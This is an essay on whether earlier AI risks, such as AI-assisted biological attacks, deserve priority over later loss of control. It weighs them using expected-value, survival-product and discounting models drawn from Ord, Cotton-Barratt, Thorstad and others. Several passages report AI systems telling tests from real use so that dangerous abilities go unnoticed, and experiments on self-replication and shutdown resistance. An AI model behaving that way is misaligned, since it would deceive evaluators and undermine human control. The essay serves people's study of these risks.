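# Should AI risks that arrive earlier be dealt with first? Timing and priority among AI catastrophes

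## What does it mean to rank AI risks by when they arrive?

The harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could do will not all come at once. Some, such as fraud with faked video, already happen every day. Others may come within a few years, as AI systems get better at biology and at breaking into computers, and still others depend on systems more capable than any that exist. The governments, companies, charities and researchers who try to prevent these harms have limited money and staff, so they have to choose what to work on first. One obvious approach is to deal with the earliest harms first. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since at least 2014 about when that approach makes sense for catastrophes, which differ enormously in size and which people may not get a second chance to prevent.

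Two dangers illustrate the question. In the first, within the next few years, a group uses an AI system to help it make and release a dangerous pathogen. This is an example of misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm. In the second, some years later, humanity loses control of its AI systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend in ways that people can no longer correct. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the United Kingdom's 2023 AI Safety Summit focused on both misuse and loss of control.

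Some evidence supports putting the attack first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international group of experts that AI is lowering the expertise such misuse requires. Loss of control requires more, and Bengio and colleagues list three conditions: systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published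 in August, treats experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown as early evidence about components of loss of control, not as evidence that current systems could cause it in full.

The biological attack is therefore the earlier risk here and the loss of control the later one, though this order is an assumption that evidence could overturn. The later risk would also do more damage. An attack that killed a million people would be among the worst crimes in history, but nearly all of humanity would survive. A loss of control might leave nobody able to recover. This kind of outcome is usually called an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects.

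Such a catastrophe is hard to date because it may not be a single event. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is a standard work on the subject, thinks of it as one decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a second possibility, in which smaller AI harms accumulate until they cross a critical threshold. Such an accumulation would have only a vague date, or none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also allows for a gradual loss of control as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. The relevant date for planning would then be the last moment when people could still change course, which might come years before anyone recognised a catastrophe.

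### The worse danger and the next unit of work

Priority here means where the next unit of work should go, such as the next year of a researcher's time or the next million dollars. Most rankings of AI risks are instead about which danger is worse.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. The experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a pandemic that killed two million people and the extinction of humanity fall into the same top category. The estimates also cover only the five years to 2030,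 so a danger that will probably arrive later counts only to the extent that it might arrive by then.

The experts also rated each risk on the assumption that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against it. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell by 9 percentage points, to 12%. The figure for AI misalignment, in which systems have goals that conflict with human intentions, fell by 8 points, to 9%. Saeri and colleagues caution that a large drop may mean that the experts thought the risk tractable, that mitigation was already under way, or simply that a high rating had further to fall. Each drop also reflects a whole programme of effort, which different experts may have imagined differently, so it doesn't show how much good a small addition to existing work would do.

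Let V be the value of the future that an existential catastrophe would destroy. Let a be the chance that the earlier risk causes such a catastrophe, and b the chance that the later risk does if humanity reaches it. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so the expected existential loss from the earlier risk is aV. The expected existential loss from the later risk is (1 − a)bV, because humanity reaches it only if the earlier risk has not already caused an existential catastrophe. Deaths from a survivable attack add to the earlier risk's expected loss.

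Expected loss is a natural guide to how much total effort each risk should receive. The international risk-management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, advises organisations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. Ord gives a similar rule in *The Precipice* for the whole world's effort, provided that the risks are equally tractable or that nobody knows which is more tractable. But to decide where to add effort, we also need to know how much each risk already receives. If the earlier of two risks should receive a third of all effort and already receives half, the next researcher should work on the later one.

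Marginal value is the good that one more unit of work does, given the work already being done. It determines the next step and is the product of three factors.

**marginal value = chance of facing the risk × chance that one more unit of work averts it × value saved**

The first two factors come from Cotton-Barratt (2015), *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It writes them as v(X) = p(X) × m(X), where p(X) is the probability of facing problem X and m(X) is the probability that a marginal unit of work solves it. The report omits the third factor because it compares existential catastrophes, so success saves the same thing in either case. That factor is needed when one of the risks is a mostly survivable attack. Cotton-Barratt also specifies that p(X) is an absolute probability, which does not assume that humanity gets as far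 as facing X. Using an estimate for the later risk that assumes all goes well until then would give that risk too much weight.

Some invented figures show how these factors interact. Suppose the earlier risk, an attack, has a 30% chance of arising and would kill a million people, while the later risk, loss of control, has a 10% chance and would kill all eight billion people now alive. The expected losses are 300,000 lives and 800 million lives, so the later risk is about 2,700 times worse. Now suppose that a year of a research team's work has one chance in 10,000 of averting the attack. That year would save 30 lives in expectation. The same year spent on loss of control would save 800 lives if it has one chance in a million of succeeding, but only 8 if it has one chance in 100 million. The later risk is far worse in both cases, but which risk the team should work on depends on the work's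 chance of success, the factor people know least about.

These figures count only people now alive. If V includes everyone who might live in the future, it grows by many orders of magnitude, and a million deaths barely affect the comparison. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) sets out this view, on which even a slight reduction in a very improbable existential risk has a very high expected value. The case for working on the risk of a biological attack then rests mainly on a, the chance that the attack turns out not to be survivable, or on how a survivable attack would change b. The paper makes an argument similar to the second, that present and near-term AI systems could affect existential risks from other sources. A reader who gives little weight to people not yet born will count the direct death toll much more heavily, and may rank the two dangers differently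 even if they accept the same probabilities.

### Two questions about dates

Two problems about timing are easy to confuse: how to choose between two dangers that arrive at different times, and how to plan for a single danger when nobody knows when it will arrive.

Much of the recent writing on AI timelines, or estimates of when AI will transform the world, concerns a single unknown date. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence cannot support a narrow estimate. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, gives a wide range. His most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI exists by then and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years.

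Ord recommends that society hedge. It should put more effort into preparing for early arrival than the probability alone would justify, because that is when people would be least prepared. It should also continue projects that take years to produce results. A book, for instance, needs about five years to have much effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book project keeps roughly 80% of the value it would have without that possibility. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord rejected blanket advice to take on only work that produces results within a year or two, and recommended that different people specialise in different time horizons.

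An argument for focusing on the early scenarios of one danger does not by itself show that an earlier danger, such as a biological attack, should take priority over a later one, such as loss of control. Transformative AI will arrive either early or late, and much of the work on a single danger could be useful in both cases. But a biological attack and a loss of control can both happen. The attack could destroy civilisation before any loss of control, or it could leave the world better or worse prepared for what follows. The work on the two dangers is also largely separate, since a stockpile of vaccines does nothing to correct the aims of an AI system.

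The main text of Cotton-Barratt's report compares AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years, which is one problem with two possible dates. The appendix then applies the same algebra to any two existential risks. The algebra is valid in both cases, but the main text's numerical estimates apply only to the first, because the researchers who supplied them were thinking about one danger at two dates.

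The unknown date affects the choice between dangers in one way, since they may not arrive in the order people expect. If an 80% interval for transformative AI begins three years from now, there is a 10% chance that it arrives sooner, and so some chance that loss of control comes before any serious biological attack.

### Soon, sudden and sharp

The best-known rule for ranking risks partly by date comes from chapter 6 of *The Precipice*, where Ord proposes that, other things being equal, risks deserve priority when they are soon, sudden and sharp. A sudden risk, such as a fast-spreading pandemic but not climate change, does its damage quickly and leaves the public and policymakers little time to react. A sharp risk is unlikely to be preceded by smaller disasters of the same kind that would serve as a warning.

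The three properties need not go together. A biological attack would come soon and suddenly, but failed or limited attacks might well come first, which would make it less sharp. Loss of control would probably come later but could be sharper. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until the systems are deployed. The rule provides no way to weigh arriving a few years sooner against arriving without warning.

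Ord gives three reasons why soonness should count. The most direct is that people can deal with later risks later, whereas a risk that strikes soon has to be dealt with now. This is sound if the remaining time is long enough for the work, but it may not be, so work on a distant risk can still be urgent. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, had already pointed out that some research has many stages that must be completed in sequence, and Bengio and colleagues think that managing loss of control could require substantial advance preparation.

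Ord also expects later risks to attract more resources, as humanity grows more powerful and more people notice the danger. That forecast could hold for some risks but not others. The comparison depends on how much work each risk will have received by the time it strikes, which Cotton-Barratt's models try to estimate.

The remaining reason is that people see near risks more clearly, so work on distant ones is more likely to be misdirected. Ord calls this nearsightedness. This reason is weaker when the distant danger resembles something researchers can study now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that researchers can already assess loss of control more concretely by tracking its precursors in existing systems.

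All three claims need to be tested against the particular pair of risks being compared. On the other side, the EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, notes that later risks may be larger and that building capacity now may increase the total effort against them. Ord's three reasons also affect only one part of the product, the chance that one more unit of work succeeds. They do not make the earlier risk more likely or more destructive, so a large enough difference in probability or stakes could outweigh them. Cotton-Barratt adds a reason that affects the first factor, which is that humanity may not be around to face the later risk.

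## Does a risk gain priority because it could destroy us before the later one arrives?

The most direct argument for dealing with the earlier risk first is that humanity has to survive it before it can face the later one. If an attack ended civilisation in two years, all the research on keeping control of AI systems would have protected nobody. This is pre-emption, where an earlier catastrophe prevents the later risk from ever arising.

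*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a LessWrong post, applies this argument to AI. It responds to an estimate by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. AGI here means AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. The post argues that progress will be incremental, so people will get hold of a very capable but not quite superhuman system, "AGI-1", before anyone builds AGI, and some of them will use it to do harm. As evidence, it cites image generators. The makers of DALL-E prevented users from making pornography or pictures of famous people, but users of Stable Diffusion, a similar system released more openly, promptly made both.

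On this view, the 15% applies only if the world has already survived the deliberate misuse of AGI-1. The post calls surviving misuse the dominant factor and concludes that work on misuse deserves investment ahead of work on loss of control.

In the comments, the post's author puts the unconditional risk from loss of control "well below 5%". Pre-emption alone could lower the Future Fund's 15% estimate to 5% only if misuse had about a two-in-three chance of destroying humanity first. The author also relies on two other effects. Solving misuse might make AI systems easier to control, and if misuse proved hard to solve, that might slow or stop AI research, as moratoriums slowed work on nuclear and biological weapons. Both effects could be real, but they are not pre-emption, because humanity survives. The Future Fund's estimate also assumes that someone builds AGI, which already rules out most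 of the worlds in which AGI-1 destroyed civilisation.

One commenter replied that misuse can keep humanity from facing loss of control only if the misuse is itself existential, and doubted that anything short of superintelligence could do that much damage. A survivable attack does not remove the later risk, though it may change how ready people are for it. The author answered that someone could tell each new AI release to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity, and that this would surely become dangerous somewhat earlier than innocent instructions would. The commenter thought AI would become dangerous anyway so soon afterward that preventing this misuse would give humanity little extra time.

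The commenter's point also applies to other kinds of existential misuse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) argues that even if developers learn to make AI systems pursue the right goals, human choices such as using AI-enabled weapons or deploying AI recklessly could lead to existential catastrophe. But the overview concerns transformative AI, and if only systems that powerful make existential misuse possible, it may arrive at about the same time as loss of control. The chance a that an earlier attack destroys humanity's future is therefore likely to be much smaller than the chance of a serious attack.

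### The survival product

Humanity has a future only if it survives both dangers. It survives the earlier one with probability 1 − a and, if it does, survives the later one with probability 1 − b.

**expected future = (1 − a)(1 − b)V**

Subtracting the two expected losses, aV and (1 − a)bV, from V gives the same result, (1 − a)(1 − b)V. The expected future would also be the same if loss of control came first and the attack second, as long as each kept the same chance of destroying humanity if we survived to face it.

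Suppose that a is 2% and b is 20%. These figures are invented, but they fit the two dangers as described so far, in that a is small and b is larger. The expected future is then 0.98 × 0.80, or 78.4% of V.

| Change | Expected future | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One point off a, from 2% to 1% (this also halves it) | 79.2% of V | 0.8% of V |
| One point off b, from 20% to 19% | 79.38% of V | 0.98% of V |
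| Halving b, from 20% to 10% | 88.2% of V | 9.8% of V |

Reducing the earlier risk, a, by one percentage point is worth slightly less than reducing the later risk, b, by the same amount. A world that escapes the attack still has a 20% chance of not getting through loss of control, so each point off a gains only 0.8% of V. Each point off b gains 0.98% of V, because it loses its value only in the 2% of cases in which the attack has already ended everything. The argument for dealing with misuse first includes the 2% discount on reducing the later risk but omits the 20% discount on reducing the earlier one.

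In the marginal-value formula, the value saved is therefore V for the later risk but only (1 − b)V for the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt simplifies by treating these values as equal, which slightly favours the earlier risk when the risks are separate.

Pre-emption lowers the overall chance of the later catastrophe, but only from 20% to 19.6%. Pre-emption would have to be far more likely to change anyone's priorities. If a were 60% and b 20%, cutting a by one percentage point would gain 0.8% of V, while cutting b by one point would gain only 0.4%. The LessWrong post would then be right to put misuse first, but because misuse was the bigger existential risk, and it would deserve the same priority if it arrived second.

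People seem to handle this kind of problem badly. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In an example that Elga quotes from the study, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

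Such extreme numbers exaggerate the effect. When a commenter objected that real risks are much lower, Elga worked out a milder case. With survival chances of 90% and 99%, a small improvement against the more dangerous risk is worth 10% more than the same improvement against the other. In the example with a and b, it is worth about 22% more. The number of percentage points that a year of work can remove could easily differ between the risks by more than that.

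### What the years in between are worth

Unlike a later catastrophe, an earlier one would take away the years people would have lived between the two dates. The product leaves out this difference because it counts only the future that follows if humanity survives both dangers.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán uses a model that includes the years between the dangers. In each period humanity either goes extinct or survives and adds that period's value to the total. With only two dangers, let u be the value of the years between them, and let V now be the value of everything after the later one. The expected value of the future is then (1 − a)u + (1 − a)(1 − b)V. Cutting the earlier risk by one percentage point now also saves part of u, and it is worth more than cutting the later risk by the same amount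 if u is greater than (b − a)V. In the example, this means the years between must be worth more than 18% of everything that comes after the later danger.

How much the years between the two dangers matter depends on whose lives count. Suppose the dangers are ten years apart and people now alive would otherwise live another 40 years on average. If only those people count, each has an average of 10 years at stake between the dangers (u) and 30 after the later one (V). Cutting the earlier risk by one percentage point then saves an average of 0.34 years of life per person, against 0.29 for the same cut to the later risk. Even so, halving the later risk (b) saves 2.9 years per person, more than eight times as much as halving the earlier one (a). If future generations count too, ten years are a tiny share of the total. One of Muñoz Morán's examples assumes a one-in-five chance of extinction over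 the next century and a much lower risk after that. The expected future is then about 5,100 years, and ten years are about 0.2% of it.

Nobody in this debate denies that the intervening lives matter, but people disagree about how much weight later lives should have beside them. The disagreement goes back at least to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a war that kills most of humanity with one that kills everyone. In the retelling in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, a person who counts only the present generation will see most of the harm in the step from peace to the first war. Parfit argued that if all generations count equally, the step from the first war to extinction is much worse, because it prevents every later generation from existing.

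#### Preferring sooner benefits as such

Some people give later benefits less weight simply because they come later. Economists call this pure time preference and express it as an annual discount rate. The possibilities that future people may be richer or may not exist are separate reasons for discounting.

Pure time preference strengthens the case for reducing the earlier risk first, because it raises u relative to V. Suppose that every year is equally good, that the future is very long and that the dangers are ten years apart. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the decade between them is worth about 22% of everything after it. This is just above the 18% threshold, so cutting the earlier risk by a percentage point is worth slightly more than cutting the later one by the same amount. The break-even rate is about 1.7%. At 0.1%, the decade is worth only 1% of what follows, and cutting the later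 risk is still worth more.

Economists disagree about the rate. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, report that work in macroeconomics and finance suggests 2% to 5% a year, while some economists, such as Nicholas Stern, argue for zero on ethical grounds. Martin and Pindyck use 2% for their estimates but regard the rate as a choice for policymakers, with no single correct value. The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists discounting the well-being of future people as one way to resist the case for existential risk reduction, though the paper's argument does not rely on it.

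At a discount rate of 2% a year, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as that of someone living today, and the vast future that makes existential catastrophes special counts for only as much as about 50 years at today's value. The date then matters more in choosing between the two dangers, but both lose much of their priority over ordinary problems.

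#### Preparations that come to nothing

A long preparation can also fail because something unrelated happens first, a possibility sometimes called background hazard. Whether this favours prioritising the earlier risk depends on what the unrelated event does.

If another catastrophe ends humanity between the two dates, it destroys the future that either kind of work would have saved. A nuclear war that did this would make research on loss of control useless, and a successful defence against the attack would have preserved only the years before the war. Extinction from other causes therefore acts like a discount rate, and favours work on the earlier risk only through u.

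Other events leave the future intact but make the preparation useless. Muñoz Morán gives the example of a law restricting the computing power available for AI, which a new government might overturn after five years. Or someone else might have taken the same precaution a few years later, so that acting early added only those years of protection. Let k be the chance that work on the later risk still makes a difference when that risk arrives. A point off b is then worth k(1 − a)V, and in the numerical example this is less than the value of a point off a once k drops below about 82%. If the risks are ten years apart, a 2% annual chance that something makes the work pointless is enough to push k that low.

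The philosopher Christian Tarsney includes such events in a model of attempts to influence the far future. Thorstad explains that Tarsney calls them exogenous nullifying events and counts both good and bad ones, because either a lucky rescue or a disaster can make a precaution pointless. Thorstad's version keeps only the bad ones and treats them as extinctions. Muñoz Morán suspects that the effects of risk reduction rarely last more than 50 years. All three accept in principle that later events can nullify earlier efforts, but the rate remains in dispute. A 50-year limit would weaken the case for preparing for a danger in the next century, but it would not justify neglecting one that may arrive in ten years.

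### When other risks shrink the prize

So far V has stood for whatever lies beyond the two dangers. But humanity will face other risks too, and the higher they are, the less there is to save. Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) shows that this has an odd consequence for people who think the world is very dangerous.

The argument starts from a deliberately simple model adapted from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth of value if r is 20% and almost a thousand if r is 0.1%.

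Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected centuries after it, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%, because when the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk, but the expected future is proportionally shorter.

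If the project instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism about the risk makes it less valuable. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth half a century of value when r is 2%, but a twentieth of a century when r is 20%.

Thorstad applies the point to biological risk, the source of the earlier danger here. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. One of their three models implied a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds an overall extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme reduces only the current century's risk, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. These results depend heavily on the assumed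 20% risk. If the overall risk is 1% a century and the reduction lasts, as originally assumed, the estimate stays at $18 to $50.

Risks from other sources do not change which of the two AI dangers deserves the next unit of existential risk work. If humanity has a chance s of surviving everything else, the gains from working on each danger are both multiplied by s, so their ratio stays the same. A lower s does make both gains smaller compared with benefits that don't depend on a long future, such as saving a million people from an attack that would have killed them. Someone pessimistic about the long run therefore has more reason to work on the earlier risk because of its direct death toll, even though the chance that it would destroy us before the later one arrives adds little.

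#### The time of perils

The value of V would again be enormous if the present is a "time of perils", an idea that Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this assumption, risk is high for a while and then falls permanently to a low level, so surviving the dangerous period would secure a very long future.

This works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Suppose risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and a project cuts this century's risk by a tenth. In the simple model, the project is worth a tenth of a century. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01% a century, the project is worth about 160 centuries, or 16 if risk falls only to 0.1%. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the project is worth only three centuries even if risk then falls to 0.01%, because humanity would probably not reach the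 safe period.

Muñoz Morán added a second dangerous period after the first. This reduced the value of cutting risk now by roughly a fifth to a quarter, about as much as a b of 20% reduces the value of work on the earlier risk. One more danger ahead therefore doesn't greatly weaken the case for cutting risk now, though an endless series of dangers would.

Thorstad doubts that the perils will end soon enough. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has given people new powers of destruction, and later technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would reduce risk so much so quickly. Settling other planets would help mainly against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in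 six for all existential risks together.

Thorstad thinks Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument is the best of the three. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may be advanced enough to build dangerous technologies but not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety. Economic growth would raise risk at first, then lower it as people became richer and had more to lose. Thorstad objects that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas the risks that most worry pessimists come from technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, although each country would rather others paid for safety.

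The paper sets aside the most important possibility for AI, that advanced AI might itself end the perils by helping a single authority manage every other risk. Loss of control would then be close to the last great danger, and surviving it would be worth far more than the simple model implies. The value of work on the earlier risk would rise in the same proportion, because humanity has to survive both dangers to reach that safer period.

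Even a small chance of this outcome matters. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) rejects Thorstad's conclusion, starting from the idea that the future could hold as many as 10^52 people. Even with Thorstad's much smaller numbers, giving a 1% probability to the case worth 160 centuries adds 1.6 centuries to the project's expected value, 16 times what the simple model gives it. Thorstad's result is a good reason not to assume that V is enormous, but a weaker reason to treat V as small, unless one is very confident that the perils will last.

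### Catastrophes that leave survivors

In all these models, a catastrophe leaves nobody to face the next one. The earlier risk here would probably leave billions of people alive, and when a catastrophe is survivable, other risks can have the opposite effect. Martin and Pindyck study how a society should choose which of several large, survivable catastrophes to avert.

In Martin and Pindyck's main model, consumption per person grows at a steady rate until a catastrophe permanently cuts it by a random fraction. Each type of catastrophe strikes independently, at a constant average rate, and can strike more than once. People value extra consumption less as they get richer, and η (eta), the coefficient of relative risk aversion, measures how much less. Martin and Pindyck mostly assume η is above 1.

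They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by w, the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever to be rid of it. The cost is τ (tau), the permanent tax on consumption that would pay for doing so. Both have to be converted into changes in well-being:

**B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1**

Society should then choose to avert the set of catastrophes for which (1 + the sum of the Bs), divided by the product of the (1 + K)s, is largest. Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "Benefits Add, Costs Multiply". If society is already going to avert one catastrophe, it should avert a second only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁, so the second needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost when the first project is more valuable.

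A two-period example shows why. Two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. With η at 2, people would give up 40% of their consumption, now and at that date, to avert either one. If averting each one costs 35%, both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but society does best by averting only one. Welfare, which is negative in this model, is −5 if society does nothing, −4.62 if it averts one catastrophe and −4.73 if it averts both. The second sacrifice hurts more because people have already given up 35% of their consumption. They would give up 60% to avert both together, well below twice 40%.

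Starting with the most valuable project and working down the list can also fail. In another example, with three catastrophes, society should avert the first if it can avert only one. Averting all three is better than that, but the best choice is to avert only the second and third. In general, planners have to compare every possible combination.

The paper applies the rule to rough estimates for seven catastrophes, including bioterrorism and climate change. It assumes that a bioterrorist attack happens on average once in 25 years and cuts consumption by about 3%, with deaths converted into an equivalent loss of consumption. A climate catastrophe happens on average once in 250 years and cuts consumption by 20%. With η at 2, society should avert bioterrorism and accept the climate risk. With η at 4, the choice reverses, because people who are more averse to risk care much more about the severe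 outcome. The climate risk then takes priority even though bioterrorism is likely to happen first and the estimates use a discount rate of 2%.

In the survival product, a larger b makes it less valuable to remove a, because a saved world is more likely to perish later. In Martin and Pindyck's model, a second risk can make it more valuable to remove the first. In the two-period example, people would give up 33% of their consumption to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one, and 40% if a second will strike as well. The second catastrophe leaves people poorer, so whatever they still have matters more to them. This effect disappears when η equals 1, and society can then judge each project separately. The effect also does not arise with extinction, because no one survives to be poorer.

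The survival product also leaves out costs, while Martin and Pindyck's most striking results involve projects that take a large share of total consumption. The usual cost-benefit rule is a good approximation for a few projects whose benefits and costs are both small relative to the economy. Preventing a global catastrophe has a large benefit, so the hurdle stays high even when the work is cheap. But a research programme that costs a tiny fraction of world consumption could easily clear it if it had a reasonable chance of success. Their result is therefore a poor reason to fund work on only one of the two AI dangers.

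For the earlier risk, the survival product covers the small chance *a* that an attack ends everything, and Martin and Pindyck's model covers the much greater chance that it leaves the world poorer. But their model assumes that catastrophes strike independently, so a survivable attack in it can't make a later loss of control any more or less likely.

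## If we survive an early crisis, does it make the later catastrophe more likely?

Suppose the biological attack happens, a million people die and the world recovers. If the attack hasn't changed humanity's ability to deal with loss of control, that later risk still has a chance b of causing an existential catastrophe, and the expected loss from it is still bV. The attack then matters only for its own deaths and damage. This independence reply is the natural answer to anyone who thinks an earlier risk matters more simply because it comes on the way to the later one.

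The reply depends on the attack changing nothing else, which is hard to believe. A disaster on that scale would alter budgets, governments and public opinion, and any of these could affect b. Let q be the chance of a survivable crisis and d the amount by which the crisis raises b, so that d is negative if the crisis lowers b. Set a, the chance that the earlier risk ends everything, to zero. The later risk is then b + d if the crisis happens and b if it doesn't, which averages b + qd. The possibility of a crisis therefore adds this much to the expected existential loss:

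**q × d × V**

The same term appears when a is above zero, as long as q is the overall chance of a crisis that humanity survives.

If b is 20%, as before, q is 20% and d is 3 percentage points (all invented figures), the crisis adds 0.2 × 0.03 × V, or 0.6% of V, to the expected loss. If people instead treat the crisis as a warning and act on it, so that b falls by 3 points, the crisis reduces the expected loss by the same amount.

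| Effect of the crisis on b (d) | b after a crisis | Average b | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 3 points | 23% | 20.6% | 0.6% of V more |
| None | 20% | 20% | None |
| Lowers it by 3 points | 17% | 19.4% | 0.6% of V less |

These effects are large compared with the attack itself, even counting only people now alive. If loss of control would kill all eight billion of them, 0.6% of V is 48 million expected deaths, while a 20% chance of an attack that kills a million people is 200,000. The indirect effect equals the direct toll when d is only one-eightieth of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate d that finely, and people disagree about its sign. Someone who thinks the crisis is equally likely to raise or lower b by 3 percentage points has an expected d of zero, so they end up agreeing with the independence reply even though they think the crisis would change b.

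The formula also gives the value of different kinds of work. With d at 3 points, cutting q, the chance of the crisis, by one percentage point saves 0.03% of V, while cutting b by one point saves 1%. Leaving aside the lives it saves directly, preventing the crisis is the better choice only if q is at least 33 times easier to cut by a point than b. People can also reduce d by preparing for the decisions a crisis would force. Cutting d by one point saves 0.2% of V, more than six times as much as cutting q by one point.

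### Fewer people and less money

A crisis could kill the people who would have dealt with the later risk, use up the money for their work or weaken the institutions that employ them. But the crisis raises b only if it damages the ability to control AI more than it slows AI development. If a disaster stopped both AI development and safety research for five years, the world would face the later risk five years later, about as prepared as it would have been without the disaster.

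*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that a severe pandemic could make a later AI catastrophe more likely. Governments would be fully occupied with the disease and might miss their chance to regulate AI, while AI companies carried on at nearly their usual pace. This seems plausible, since data centres can keep running when offices and parliaments have to close. Few people understand both AI and security, and after an AI-assisted attack governments would probably move many of them to biological safeguards. But a pandemic that badly damaged the economy could also cut investment in AI and disrupt the supply of chips, and nobody has estimated which effect would be larger.

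### Attention to one danger and attention to another

There is much more evidence on whether one danger distracts people from another. In AI, the debate has mostly been about whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, rather than the reverse. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that it does, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only some of the possible risks, and money spent on one problem is not available for another. They also think rules designed for superintelligence may suit other problems badly. For instance, limits on releasing AI models openly could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. If attention and money are this limited, an early attack could draw both away from work on loss of control.

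*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested the claim with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

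The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. The main sign of distraction came from the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third study found no such effect.

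*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, another LessWrong post, concludes that the distraction claim is untrue. The experiments can't support such a broad conclusion. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas Richards and colleagues are concerned with laws and funding, where choosing one thing means giving up another. Five headlines are also a much weaker stimulus than months of news about a real attack.

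Actions taken in 2023, when extinction became a prominent topic, are more relevant to laws and funding. The Biden administration's executive order on AI that October also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Attention to extinction therefore did not stop action on these harms, though there might have been more without it.

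#### Covid-19 and climate change

An early AI attack would be more like Covid-19 than like a set of headlines. The pandemic was sudden and deadly, and it came while many people were already worried about a slower danger, climate change. It let researchers test an earlier proposal by psychologists that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about one threat leaves less for others.

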